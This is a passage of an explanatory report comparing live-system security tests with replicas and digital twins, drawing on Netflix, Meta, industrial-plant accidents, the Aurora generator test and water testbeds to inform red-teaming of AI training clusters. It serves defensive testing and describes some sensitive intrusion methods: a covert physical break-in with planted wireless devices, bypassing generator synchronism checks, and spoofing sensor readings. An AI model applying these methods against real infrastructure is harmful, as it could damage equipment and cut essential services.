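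Netflix caused failures in its live service on purpose, a practice it named chaos engineering. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues write in *Chaos Engineering* (2017) that Netflix could not reproduce its whole system for a test. Even if it could, they would still want to experiment in production, because simulated customers behave differently from real ones and a replica's DNS settings may differ from those in production. A program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines on weekdays. Once a month, engineers also simulate the failure of an entire Amazon cloud region by sending its users to other regions.

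*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a more controlled method. For example, to test whether customers can still watch videos if the service that remembers their place in a film fails, the platform makes two small copies of the service that calls it. Both copies run inside the production system, and each receives 1% of users. The platform makes calls to the place-remembering service fail in only one copy. If noticeably fewer people in that group manage to start a video, the engineers have found a weakness. This is much closer to a live test than to a replica, because the copies handle real customers and depend on the real services around them.

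Several rules limit the damage:

- Experiments run only on weekdays between 9am and 5pm, when engineers are at work.
- All the experiments running at once may affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region.
- The platform stops an experiment automatically if customers suffer too much. Netflix's normal monitoring data could be five minutes old, so the team built a separate feed that updates every second.
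- No experiments run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region with problems.

It is still hard to choose the size of an experiment. Hochstein (2018) explains in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix* that too much failure causes needless trouble for customers, while too little may not reveal whether there is a weakness.

The experiments found incorrectly set time limits and services that were more critical than their owners had intended. In one experiment, the platform delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. The software calling the service waited so long for each reply that all its threads (the workers that handle requests) were occupied, and it had to reject new requests. The remedy was a shorter time limit.

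Basiri and colleagues don't compare these findings with results from a staging environment, so it isn't clear how many of the problems would have shown up in a good copy. The stuck threads depended on load and response times, which are hard to reproduce. But the team found some of the inconsistent time limits without an experiment, by collecting the live system's settings in one place. For such problems, reading the live configuration is safer than either kind of test.

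Experiments on live systems also miss some failures. Netflix once made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's machines appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had run on the real system but had not tested this failure, much as CrowdStrike's tests had not used the value that later caused its outage.

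Engineers still disagree about where to run such experiments. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review of chaos engineering, quotes IBM, which favours production because the load is realistic, and the software company OpenText, which favours test environments. The review generally supports using production if engineers can control the failures they cause.

### Emptying a data centre at Meta

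Meta, formerly Facebook, tests failures on a larger scale. Data Center Knowledge (2016) reports that the practice began after Hurricane Sandy, when engineers wondered what would happen if the company lost a whole data centre or region. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes the system the company built for this. The system "drains" a data centre by moving its traffic elsewhere in a safe order. Engineers test it several times a week by draining a real data centre that is working normally. Every quarter they go further and cut a data centre off from the rest of the network.

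The first drain tests took more than 10 hours, with many interruptions as engineers found dependencies between services or triggered failures. In one test, engineers restored a data centre's web traffic after 55 minutes, but not a service that the web servers needed. Errors continued until someone restored that service more than five hours later. Facebook added the dependency to its instructions. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that drain tests identified dependencies more accurately than analysing logs and records of requests. Their finding is stronger evidence for live tests than Netflix's, because they compared live tests with another method on the same system.

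As the tests improved, the time needed to move all user traffic out of a data centre fell to under 40 minutes. Maelstrom moves traffic in small steps and checks the health of the affected services at each one. If a check fails, it waits for a person to intervene, which happens about once in several dozen tests. Facebook also keeps enough spare capacity for the other data centres to take over the work. The tests have helped in more than 100 real emergencies. But after one real network failure, a storage system copied data at more than 10 times its normal rate to catch up, which slowed other services on the same network.

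Only some of these precautions would work on a training cluster. A red team could adopt the automatic stop, perhaps triggered by a sudden rise in the time each training step takes, although that wouldn't detect silent corruption. Netflix's office-hours rule would make a test safer but would rule out testing the night shift. The biggest difference is that Netflix can expose 1% of its users to a fault and Meta can send users to another data centre, whereas every GPU in a synchronous run takes part in every step. A red team would have to limit the test's reach in other ways, for example to one login server or one small job running beside the main one.

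Meta does some of its testing and training outside production. @Scale's *Safe Change Management in Meta Data Centers* (2024) describes how the company combines automated tests, simulation and gradual releases for network changes, which it considers the biggest cause of network outages. @Scale (2026) describes mandatory drills in which engineers practise recovery in a low-stakes environment, because major outages are so rare that they seldom use the tools otherwise. A replica suits these drills well because engineers are learning a known procedure rather than looking for unknown faults.

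### Digital twins of AI data centres

Microsoft had to build its own emulator, but a developer can now rent something similar for an AI data centre. The chipmaker Nvidia offers two DSX products that it calls digital twins. Omniverse DSX Blueprint models the building and its equipment in 3D, so that planners can compare sites, GPUs, energy use and costs. DSX Air simulates the computing side. *NVIDIA DSX Air* (Kartal, 2026), a presentation by an Nvidia marketing engineer, describes how it grew from a simulator for network switches into a platform for whole AI data centres. Miller (2026), a journalist who covers data centres, reports that Nvidia announced DSX Air in March 2026 and made the Omniverse blueprint generally available at the same time.

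Nvidia's announcement describes DSX Air as a high-fidelity simulation of its GPUs, network cards and switches that customers can connect to other companies' storage, scheduling and security software. Customers can build a data centre in simulation before the hardware arrives. After the data centre opens, they can keep using the simulation to test upgrades and patches before applying them. Nvidia's demonstration included a Check Point firewall running on simulated data processing units, which are programmable network cards that can enforce security rules. Nvidia says security firms can use a customer's simulation to find vulnerabilities and check policies before the real system goes live.

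Nvidia also says customers have cut the time from installation to a model's first output from weeks or months to days or hours. It names three users of DSX Air. CoreWeave, a cloud company, simulates and checks its systems before the hardware arrives. Siam.AI, a Thai cloud provider, used DSX Air to check its design and train staff in advance, and Hydra Host uses it to test software that sets up GPU servers. Nvidia's accounts include no measured deployment times for these companies, no counts of faults found and no comparison between a simulation and the finished data centre.

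A simulation built before the hardware arrives can't contain the drift that builds up later. It also isn't a digital twin in the strict sense, because no real system exists yet to supply it with data. In security tests, DSX Air looks most useful for checking configuration, such as whether one customer's jobs can reach another's storage. It's much less clear whether an exploit against a GPU's firmware would behave the same way on a simulated GPU.

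A developer with a working cluster could test whether the simulation matches the live network by listing which machines can reach the checkpoint storage in each and investigating every difference. This check would put little load on the cluster, and engineers could repeat it after each major change.

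## Security tests that disrupted working industrial plants

Netflix and Meta can break parts of their own services because other machines take over the work, but an industrial plant often has no backup machines. Its control system is the set of computers that runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. Many of these are programmable logic controllers, small devices that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. Security tests have made such systems fail, sometimes with traffic that would barely affect an office computer.

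### Three accidents

The best-known cases come from *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Two of them began with a ping sweep, in which a program sends a brief message to every address on a network and records which ones reply.

One sweep covered a live network that controlled 9-foot robotic arms. An arm whose controller had been on standby swung 180 degrees. A person was in the room but out of the arm's reach. The other sweep was meant only to list the machines on a chip factory's network, but it froze a system that controlled production, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

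In the third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network. They strayed into a section connected directly to the control system, and the control system locked up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours, and its customers lost service. Limiting the test to the office network did not protect the pipelines, apparently because nothing on the network enforced the limit.

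These accidents show that a test can do serious harm, but not how often tests do. Duggan chose them as warnings and doesn't count the tests that went well. Three accidents in 30 tests would be alarming, while three in 30,000 would suggest that testing is fairly safe. Duggan also gives no dates or company names, so the details are hard to check. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) repeats all three stories, but cites only Duggan for them, so it adds no independent evidence. (Operational technology is a broader name for computers that monitor or control physical equipment.)

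### Why harmless traffic stopped machines

Duggan blames weak processors, slow networks and untested software. Plants keep their controllers much longer than offices keep their computers, so the processors are often generations out of date and easy to overload. The networks are often old, and a scanner can send more traffic than they can carry. The software that handles network messages may contain bugs that normal use never triggers. A controller might exchange the same few kinds of message for years before a scanner sends it something different. CrowdStrike's bug similarly stayed hidden until an update used the last field.

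Too much network traffic can disrupt a plant even when no one is running a security test. NIST describes how operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had to shut down a reactor manually in 2006, after controllers stopped responding and two water pumps failed. The plant had duplicate controllers in case one broke, but both were on the same network. Later tests showed that the devices crashed when they received too much traffic.

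A slower scan reduces the risk of overload, but it can still trigger a bug. *Active Network Scanning in OT Environments* (Blomgren, 2019) describes a deliberately gentle scan at a car manufacturer, which the team ran while the production line was down for maintenance. The scan still triggered a hidden flaw in a drive that controlled a motor's speed, and the drive shut itself off. Other network faults could also have triggered the flaw, which the drive's manufacturer later fixed. Blomgren works for Belden, a company involved in the scan, and has an interest in presenting it as a success. But the case suggests a useful compromise between a replica and a live test, which is to scan the real machines with their real settings at a time when a failure would not stop production.

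### Sandia's safer methods

Testers usually find the machines on a network, then the services (programs that accept connections) on each machine, then the weaknesses in those services. For each step, Duggan recommends methods that send no test traffic to the working system. The last column of the table, which is not from Duggan, follows mostly from how the methods work.

| What the testers want to know | Usual method | Duggan's substitutes | What the substitutes can miss |
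|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines are on the network? | Ping sweep | Read the switches' address tables and the routers' settings, follow the cables, or listen to existing traffic | Machines that send no traffic, unless someone finds the cable |
| Which services does each machine run? | Port scan, which tries to connect to each machine's numbered entry points | List the open ports from the machine itself, or scan a duplicate | Whether an attacker elsewhere on the network could reach the service |
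| Which services have weaknesses? | Vulnerability scan | Check the software's version on the machine and look it up in a public list of flaws, or scan a duplicate | Flaws nobody has published, and any difference between the duplicate and the original |

Some of the substitutes reveal more than a scan would. A list of open ports taken from the machine itself includes services that a firewall hides from the scanner, and router settings can show forgotten connections between networks. Passive listening is more limited. NIST notes that it often takes days, cannot find devices that aren't communicating, and usually cannot inspect encrypted traffic.

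Specialists still disagree about how much this matters. *ICS Asset Inventory*, a research paper on one model of Siemens controller, contrasts vendors who call passive analysis the "gold standard" with a 2024 study in which more active methods found much more information.

Duggan thinks the gentler methods can supply most, if not all, of the information testers want. This is plausible if testers want a list of machines and their known flaws, but the methods can't show whether defenders would notice an attack, because reading settings and listening to traffic gives defenders nothing to detect. An attack on a duplicate usually doesn't appear in the live plant's monitoring either.

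Safety rules also prevent testers from taking plant staff by surprise. Duggan says that operators must know about any assessment and be ready to respond to problems immediately. If the plant can be run by hand, people who know how must be present. CPNI's *Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems*, an older official British guide, recommends that testers and plant staff work together throughout, so that staff can learn from the testers and fix weaknesses as they are found. These precautions are sensible in a plant where a mistake could injure someone, but tests run this way don't show how staff would react to a surprise attack.

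### A covert test of a working plant

Some plant owners have accepted more risk by allowing covert tests. Automation World, a trade magazine, interviewed a four-person red team from the security company Industrial Defender about one such test. Usually only senior managers know about Industrial Defender's red team tests, and the testers carry letters with emergency phone numbers in case someone catches them.

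After several days of watching the plant, one tester dressed as a contractor and came in through a weak point in the rear fence. He chatted with two men outside a control room, walked in and plugged a laptop into the control network. The men sat down and kept talking while his laptop scanned the network. He also hid a wireless device in a cabinet so the team could connect from outside.

Two other testers walked past an empty security desk in an office building outside the fence. They hid a second wireless device in a printer room and used it to reach the plant network from their car. A guard at the front gate stopped the fourth tester, who had a fake work order. But the tester claimed to have come to the wrong site, and the guard left him alone several times in a hut where entry badges were hanging.

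A replica of the control network would not have revealed these weaknesses, because the attack depended on a gap in the fence, a forgotten cable between buildings and people's politeness on a Friday. The company says it has run five full tests like this and achieved its objective each time without being discovered. The tests show that the defenders missed attacks that a cooperative assessment would never have attempted, but five tests by a company that sells them can't establish how well plants in general detect intruders.

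In the covert test, the team also did what Duggan warns against and scanned a live control network without the operators' knowledge. The team reports no damage. Its members had experience with control systems, agreed rules with the client in advance and probed cautiously once inside. Depending on the contract, they might stop when they gained administrator access. Such scans are still risky, because a single old controller could have malfunctioned and stopped the plant.

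### Current guidance and newer evidence

NIST's current advice is close to Duggan's. It calls for "extreme caution" with active scans and recommends running them during planned outages whenever possible. For penetration tests, it suggests a replicated, virtualised or simulated system as one alternative to the live plant, and warns that operators may have to take the live system offline before testing it. It also tells testers on neighbouring office networks to take extra care that their tests don't spread into the control network, as happened at the gas utility.

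NIST lets each organisation choose between a live system and a replica based on its own analysis of the risks, as it does in its general testing guide. It expects penetration tests only for systems where a failure would have a high impact. Even for those, it dropped the usual requirement for an independent team because people with the right skills may be hard to find.

Among the rules for North America's power grid, myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 3.2.1* also allows an active assessment in a test environment, or in production if the testers minimise adverse effects. For tests of configuration changes, myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 1.5.2* requires operators who use a test environment to document how it differs from production and how they accounted for the differences. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for security tests on a replica, which would make Le's advice to list what a testbed leaves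 out a formal requirement.

The guidance may soon change. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes more advice on building automation and digital twins, both of which matter to data centres, but doesn't mention penetration testing.

There is little newer evidence of harm. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Industrial Control System Security within NASA's Critical and Supporting Infrastructure* (2017) describes a vulnerability scan that made equipment fail and cut off communication with an Earth science spacecraft. NASA could not collect data until the spacecraft's next orbital pass. Publicly documented cases from 2020 onwards are hard to find, and NIST's 2023 list of accidents includes no disruptive tests beyond Duggan's three. Testers may have become more careful, or plants, which have little reason to publicise their accidents, may keep them private.

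Laboratory measurements are better evidence of how scanning affects industrial equipment than a lack of reported disruptions. *Impact of Active Scanning Tools for Device Discovery in Industrial Networks* (Hanka, Niedermaier and colleagues, 2021) tested five scanning tools on seven programmable logic controllers. Most of the controllers showed measurable effects, ranging from a few milliseconds to several hundred. Some scans gathered the required information without any effect.

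A delay of a few hundred milliseconds could be harmless while a large tank fills, but not on a fast production line. Because the danger depends on the scanner, the controller and the process, a blanket ban on active scanning is probably too strict. A plant can try a scanner on a spare controller of the same model, with the same firmware and settings, before using it on the live network. This greatly reduces the uncertainty, though a spare with nothing attached can't show how a delay would affect the machinery.

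### How far the warnings apply to a training cluster

Most of a training cluster is sturdier than these plants. Its servers have modern processors, fast networks and widely used operating systems already exposed to many kinds of traffic, so a ping sweep is very unlikely to crash them. A single half-second delay would lengthen one of Meta's 20-second training steps by at most 2.5%. If a server does crash, the operator can restart the run from a checkpoint. The chip factory could not restore its wafers that way, and a checkpoint could not have undone an injury if the robotic arm had hit someone.

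Some parts of a server are more like plant equipment. For example, the network software in the baseboard management controller has probably had much less testing than the server's main operating system. Specialised network cards and switches could have similar weaknesses. A red team should try its scanner on one spare server before using it on thousands of identical ones.

In a training cluster, the old warnings about security tests apply most directly to the data centre's power and cooling. The industrial control systems that run them may have the same fragile software as those in a factory. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that when a data centre lost its chilled-water cooling, the temperature rose by 50 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit) within minutes, and staff had to shut the equipment down to prevent damage. The report doesn't explain why the cooling failed. A modern training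 cluster packs more heat into each rack, so its operators might have less time to react. Checkpoints would save most of the training progress, but they wouldn't protect the chips from heat.

The inspector general also warns that a security plan may omit a cooling controller in a basement or closet because it seems unimportant, although an attacker could use it to shut down the data centre. The auditors also found connections to larger networks in control systems that NASA officials believed were isolated. If a training cluster has a similar connection, a red team authorised to attack only the servers could repeat the gas utility's accident. The developer should trace these connections before the test and block the red team's traffic to the building's controllers, because a written rule against touching them won't stop an automated scanner set to the wrong address range.

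Repairs after a test can also be dangerous. At NASA, a security update restarted a computer connected to a large engineering oven. The restart stopped the software that controlled the oven's temperature, and the resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware. It also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours. If a red team finds an outdated cooling controller, engineers should test the update on a duplicate before installing it on the original.

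Servers produce heat whenever they are on, so a break in training doesn't make it safe to scan the cooling system. The scan should wait until staff can switch the servers off or backup cooling can carry the whole load. Until then, the developer can use Duggan's passive methods on the live controllers and run active attacks only on a duplicate.

The developer could test whether the defenders would notice an attack on the cooling system by connecting a spare controller to the live network but not to any pumps. NIST describes a similar use of decoys, which raise an alarm when an intruder touches them and don't interfere with the equipment. If the red team attacked only the spare, the alerts would reach the real defenders on an ordinary shift, with little risk to the cooling. The test would not show whether the attack could stop the pumps, because that requires a controller connected to a physical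 or simulated cooling system.

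## Testbeds and digital twins of industrial plants

Operators can test attacks on a replica when attacking a working plant would be too risky. Some replicas exist only as software, while others use full-size machinery that researchers are free to break. In the best-known case, a US government laboratory bought a large generator to destroy in a test.

### The Aurora generator test

In 2006, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wanted to show that a cyberattack could damage equipment as badly as a physical attack. The control-system engineer Joe Weiss explains in *18 years later* (Control Global, 2025) that earlier demonstrations had failed to hold decision-makers' attention.

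The researchers chose a known weakness of alternating-current machines. A generator connected to a power grid turns in step with it, but soon drifts out of step if a circuit breaker cuts the connection. If the breaker then closes again, the grid forces the generator back into step, which puts great strain on the shaft. Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack* compares this to throwing a moving car into reverse on a highway. Devices called protective relays control the breakers and are supposed to prevent out-of-step connections. In the Aurora attack, someone with remote access to a relay repeatedly opens the breaker and closes it while the generator is out of step.

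The laboratory first damaged a small motor this way. For the full-scale test, it bought a 27-ton diesel generator from an Alaskan oil field for $300,000, according to a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator*. It connected the generator to its own test grid. In March 2007 the researchers sent the commands, which destroyed the coupling between the engine and the generator and damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders. The attack took about three minutes, but it would have been shorter if the researchers had not stopped to assess the damage after each blow.

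Waltman writes in *Aurora* that the test took almost a year to plan. Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* puts the cost at about $2.8 million, so the generator made up about a tenth of it. WIRED's headline attributes the damage to 30 lines of code, while Weiss says the test needed no code because it used the relay's existing settings. If Weiss is right, defenders looking for malicious software would have found none.

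Engineers already knew that out-of-step connections were dangerous and could have calculated the forces. Calculating which part will fail first, and after how many blows, is much harder because it depends on details such as the condition of a rubber coupling. Nobody could dispute that the real generator was wrecked, whereas a simulated generator breaks only if its modeller has specified how, and a sceptic can always question that specification.

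No utility could reasonably have offered its own generator for the test. Weiss estimates that such damage can put equipment out of service for 9 to 18 months or longer, partly because replacements take a long time to arrive. The surges can also damage transformers and customers' motors. Control Global's *aurora is real and still not being addressed* reports that even on its own grid, the laboratory operated only the breaker at the generator, to protect its other equipment.

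The laboratory has since planned further tests on generators. The Department of Energy's *DOE-ID NEPA CX Determination* describes barrier walls around the generators, as well as extra controllers for hardware-in-the-loop tests, which can be run without destroying a generator.

### The dispute over generators in service

The laboratory's precaution left the test open to criticism. A generator's own breaker normally has a synchronism check, which stops the breaker from closing unless the generator and the grid are in step. GE Digital Energy, which sells protection equipment, points out that the test lacked this check and considers typical generator protection very reliable.

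In *Myth or Reality*, Zeller (2010) explains how an attacker could bypass the check by using a different breaker, where the power plant joins the wider grid. When that breaker opens, the generator and the equipment around it drift out of step with the grid together, so the check at the generator detects no difference. Most other generator protection takes up to about 15 cycles of the current to respond, or a quarter of a second on a 60-hertz grid, and the attacker can reclose the breaker before then. A synchronism check on the distant breaker would respond within three cycles, so Zeller recommends installing one wherever the two systems could separate.

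According to Zeller, a backup generator that runs only when disconnected from the grid is at little risk, while one connected by a single line is the most likely target. Zeller works for a company that makes relays, so both sides of this argument have a commercial interest. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, calls Aurora a possible gap in existing protection and notes that a switching mistake could have the same effect as an attack.

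Other specialists doubt that an attacker could do it. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* quotes a 2019 report by the security company Dragos, which called an Aurora-like result "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible" to achieve by manipulating equipment directly. Weiss replies that at a 2016 conference, a team with no experience of power grids showed that it could take complete control of a modern relay. He also cites a US data centre where the motors of the cooling system's chillers were damaged when the local utility's relay reclosed, although nobody could determine whether this was an accident or an attack. Neither case shows an attacker taking over a relay and using it to damage equipment on a working grid, but the second is relevant to operators of training clusters because it affected a data centre's cooling system.

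The Aurora test established that a generator breaks if someone reconnects it to the grid out of step often enough. How many generators are at risk depends on the breakers, checks and remote connections at each site. Investigators could have estimated that number by surveying the sites' configurations rather than by wrecking a second generator. Similarly, when a red team breaks into one spare server, the attack proves that the flaw is real, and the developer can then use the live cluster's records to count the servers that have it.

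Utilities were slow to check their own sites. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability, sent them an advisory in June 2007. In October 2010, it announced a fuller recommendation and required progress reports every six months (NERC, 2010). Yet Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* (2013) found that virtually no utilities had acted. A critic quoted by Computerworld concluded that Aurora was either an expensive, overhyped demonstration or a serious flaw left unaddressed for seven years.

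Tests of the proposed remedy used real relays and a detailed simulator, but they led to another dispute, this time about which conditions to simulate. In 2011 the consultancy Quanta Technology used a real-time simulation of a grid to test commercial relays designed to stop Aurora attacks, and found that no single solution was reliable enough in every case. Weiss objected that the simulation included slower faults that the relays were never meant to handle.

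### Seven hours in a model waterworks

Researchers can use a testbed many times if the attacks don't destroy it. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design is a small working treatment plant with real pumps, valves and industrial controllers. A companion testbed, WADI, models water distribution to consumers, and a third, EPIC, models an electricity supply. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) describes the data recorded at SWaT as among the most widely used for evaluating methods that detect attacks on physical processes.

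Teams from outside attack the testbeds in an exercise called the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown, or CISS. In *CISS 2025*, Gingele, Schladt and colleagues (2025) report on their team's part in the finals. The team first received documents and recordings of network traffic, in which it found several sets of login details. It then had three hours to explore the network, but was not allowed to break into anything. Finally, it had four hours to attack. Twenty network addresses were off limits.

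The team gained administrator access to several devices and made both water systems do things their operators had not intended. One attack stopped a tank of untreated water from filling. Gingele and colleagues list 13 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. The team succeeded mostly through default passwords and controllers that accepted commands from any machine on the network. Repeated attempts to exploit outdated Windows computers failed.

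Some of these findings apply to real waterworks better than others. A plant with the same controllers probably has the same problem with unauthorised commands, unless a firewall or something similar keeps intruders from reaching the controllers. But a default password on a testbed is weak evidence about passwords anywhere else. A red team's report on a replica of a training cluster should separate the two kinds of finding, because flaws in a product are likely to exist on the live cluster too, while mistakes in setting up the replica may not.

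The exercise also showed configuration drift on a small scale. The traffic recordings that the organisers had given the team were out of date by the time of the attack. They contained the login for a router, but the team found a different model at that address, with different login details. A camera that appeared in the recordings was missing.

Four hours is a short time to attack a plant. A real intruder could wait weeks for an engineer to connect a laptop or for an inexperienced operator to come on shift. Gingele and colleagues didn't even have time to document everything they could do with some of the devices they had taken over. A team in such a hurry also has little reason to move slowly and avoid attention, so its attacks are a poor test of whether defenders could spot a patient intruder.

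The team started with a computer already connected to the control network, so the exercise did not test how an attacker would get that far. Because everyone involved in such an exercise knows the schedule, nobody has to work out whether an odd reading means an attack or a faulty sensor, or decide whether to cut off a town's water because of an unclear alarm.

Some of these limits come from the format rather than the testbed. An AI developer with its own replica could let a red team attack it for a month, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. It would be much harder to make the replica's defenders as uncertain as they would be on a normal working day.

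### Restarting an isolated grid

RADICS, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, developed tools for restoring electricity after a cyberattack and tested them on Plum Island, off the coast of Long Island. The small test grid was between a replica and a live system, since it used real electrical equipment but was isolated from the public supply. In a November 2018 exercise, utility crews had to restart the grid from a complete blackout while a red team kept attacking it.

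Restarting a dead grid is difficult even without attackers, because most power stations need electricity to start. Crews begin with a generator that can start by itself, use it to power the next one, and gradually join the live sections. The sections must be in step when they connect, for the same reason the generator in Idaho had to be in step with its grid. A false reading at this stage could lead a crew to make a bad connection and lose its progress.

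An isolated grid lets real crews make such mistakes without cutting off anyone's power. It has a big advantage over a simulator, which reproduces only the physical behaviour that someone has modelled. It also tests people better than a four-hour contest does, because the crews have to keep working with equipment they can no longer trust. But the crews on Plum Island knew the exercise was about cyberattacks, so it could not show how quickly they would have recognised one in their normal jobs. They were also restoring a grid built for the exercise, which lacked the settings and old repairs of their own utilities' networks.

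Some attacks are too destructive even for this kind of exercise. Control Global asks why the Plum Island test did not address Aurora, an attack that can wreck a generator. The organizers probably omitted it because losing a generator would have ended the exercise early and left the crews with nothing to restart.

A developer has a similar opportunity when a new section of a training cluster is installed but not yet in use. The engineers who will run it could try to keep a small training job going there while a red team interferes. The hardware would be real, and the worst likely outcome would be a delay in opening the section. The section would need its own storage and identity systems during the test, because an attack on shared ones could reach the main cluster.

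### What builders compare a testbed with

The equipment on Plum Island was real, but most testbeds are partly or wholly software, and their builders have to show that the software behaves like a plant. Ani and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Verification checks that the testbed matches its builders' specification. Validation checks that it represents the real system well enough for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the testbed is acceptable for a particular purpose.

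A testbed can pass verification and still be misleading. For example, a simulated valve may close in two seconds, as specified, while the valve in the plant takes nine because it is old and stiff. An attack that depends on the valve's speed will then turn out differently in the plant.

The table shows how many of the 41 papers that Ani and colleagues reviewed mention each kind of evaluation. The counts are converted from percentages.

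| What the builders compared the testbed with | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing mentioned | 23 |
| Published standards or reference models | 8 |
| Their own requirements | 6 |
| Earlier work | 2 |
| A real industrial control system | 1 |
| An architecture with no source given | 1 |

Of the 41 papers, 17 discussed fidelity, but only one compared its testbed with a real control system. None of the testbeds had accreditation. Comparing a testbed with a published standard is useful, but it shows only that the testbed is laid out like a typical plant. Some builders may have checked their testbeds more thoroughly than their papers report.

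Ani and colleagues mention cost and the shortage of reference data from real systems as practical reasons for the lack of validation. Plants rarely share such data because of safety and confidentiality concerns. An AI developer is in a much better position because it owns both the replica and the original and can take the same measurements on each.

Ani and colleagues searched for papers published between 2008 and 2018, and the problem persists in newer work. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh still find too few datasets based on real operational traffic and no standard way to evaluate security tools for industrial systems. They rate the fidelity of 24 testbeds, 16 as high and eight as medium. They define high fidelity as requiring real industrial hardware or a hardware-in-the-loop system, but one testbed rated high is an emulation platform built on virtual machines, while a physical laboratory is rated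 only medium. Even if applied consistently, the definition would describe a testbed's components, not how closely it behaves like a plant.

In *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments*, Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar (2026) describe SIMPLE-ICS, a virtual testbed that covers a whole industrial company, from its office computers to its controllers. They built it because most existing testbeds leave out the office network, where many attacks on industrial companies begin. They then used it to run an attack campaign modelled on BlackEnergy, malware that attackers had used against Ukraine's power companies.

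Pramadi and colleagues validated the testbed by checking that each stage of an attack left visible traces, that the logs were complete, and that they could repeat the campaign. These are good tests for a system that produces data for research on attack detection. But a testbed could pass all of them without resembling any real company, so by the definitions of Ani and colleagues they are closer to verification than to validation. The testbed's logs could also be more complete than a real plant's, in which case a detection method that works on the testbed may fail in the plant.

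A digital twin can use a plant's real control software without matching the plant's physical behaviour. Udeshi, Raz and colleagues (2026), in *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that most twins reproduce what the controller does but not how its software works. A flaw in that software then stays hidden unless it visibly affects the plant. Their twin runs unmodified controller software in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the software does, and connects it to a simulated power grid. In a 60-second demonstration, demand on the grid rose suddenly and the controller adjusted a generator's output in response, while the sandbox recorded the software's system calls, network traffic, disk use and processor activity.

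This is an improvement for anyone looking for flaws in the controller, because the red team attacks the actual code. But Udeshi and colleagues don't compare the simulated grid with a physical one. The simulation also outputs only the generator's frequency and power, not the condition of its parts. An Aurora attack on this twin might therefore produce alarming readings, but it could not show a coupling tearing apart.

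### Why a twin can be wrong under attack

Comparing a twin with the plant may not be enough if all the measurements come from normal days. The coupling in the Idaho generator shows why. Suppose that a rubber coupling behaves like a spring, so that for small twists

**torque = stiffness × angle of twist**

An engineer can estimate the stiffness from measurements of the generator in normal use. But the formula stops working at the angle where the rubber tears, and the measurements contain no information about that angle because the coupling never gets near it. A model with an unbreakable coupling would fit the data as well as a model with a fragile one, and their predictions would differ only during an attack.

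The same problem affects anything that goes unused in normal operation, such as emergency valves, backup controllers and the code that handles malformed messages. Attackers look for such conditions. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh list unpredicted situations, communication delays and the behaviour of real hardware among the things that simulations reproduce poorly.

Simplifying a model can also remove the component an attacker would target. Arrieta (2021), in *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins*, compared two versions of a simulated self-driving car. One included a virtual radar and took 239 seconds to simulate a 52-second drive. The other read the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulation and took 23 seconds. The car followed almost the same path in both, so the faster version seems good enough for testing how the car keeps to its lane. But it can't be used to study an attack that deceives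 the radar, because it doesn't simulate the radar. The drive also involved only one other vehicle, which is limited evidence that the two versions agree.

Arrieta considers how to measure a twin's fidelity an open question, and notes that many possible measures need data from the real system in operation. Arrieta also cites a study in which the same twin gave different results for the same test in two simulation environments. A developer could treat such a difference as an easy warning sign, since at least one of the two results must be wrong.

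Constant updates from the plant can make a twin less reliable during an attack. At CISS, Gingele and colleagues found that they could switch a sensor into a simulation mode and enter a false value, which the controller then treated as the real reading. A digital twin that received this reading from the controller would copy the error, and could show a half-full tank while the real one was overflowing. A twin that helps defenders detect attacks therefore needs some measurements that don't pass through the controller.

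Plants keep records of emergency shutdowns and equipment failures, and manufacturers test some components until they break. Builders can use this data to check a twin's behavior in abnormal conditions, much as the US military checks its F-35 simulator against data from real flights. Training clusters have unusually rich records of routine failures, so a replica should at least reproduce how the live cluster recovers from a failed GPU.

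Those records still describe accidents, not sabotage, so a replica that correctly simulates a GPU failure might mispredict the effects of a deliberately altered checkpoint. To find out, engineers could record the replica's prediction, then alter a checkpoint of a small experimental job on the real hardware and compare the results. They should record the prediction first because it is easy to adjust a model afterwards to match the result.

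## The US military's live networks and its National Cyber Range

The US military attacks its own working networks every year and builds isolated networks for attacks that commanders won't allow on the real ones. The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the live attacks. Its public reports give general findings but leave the details of each weakness to classified versions, so they don't show how serious any particular flaw was. They are still a good record of a long argument over how much damage a red team may do to a system in use.

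### Attacks during exercises

Congress ordered the assessments in fiscal 2003 (October 2002 to September 2003). They cover the armed services and the combatant commands, which direct forces from several services in one region or for one purpose, such as transport. DOT&E's report on fiscal 2016, *Cybersecurity*, describes how they work. A red team attacks a command's networks while its staff are using them in a large military exercise. Assessors check whether the defenders notice and whether the command can still carry out its mission. The command then fixes the weaknesses, and the assessors check the repairs.

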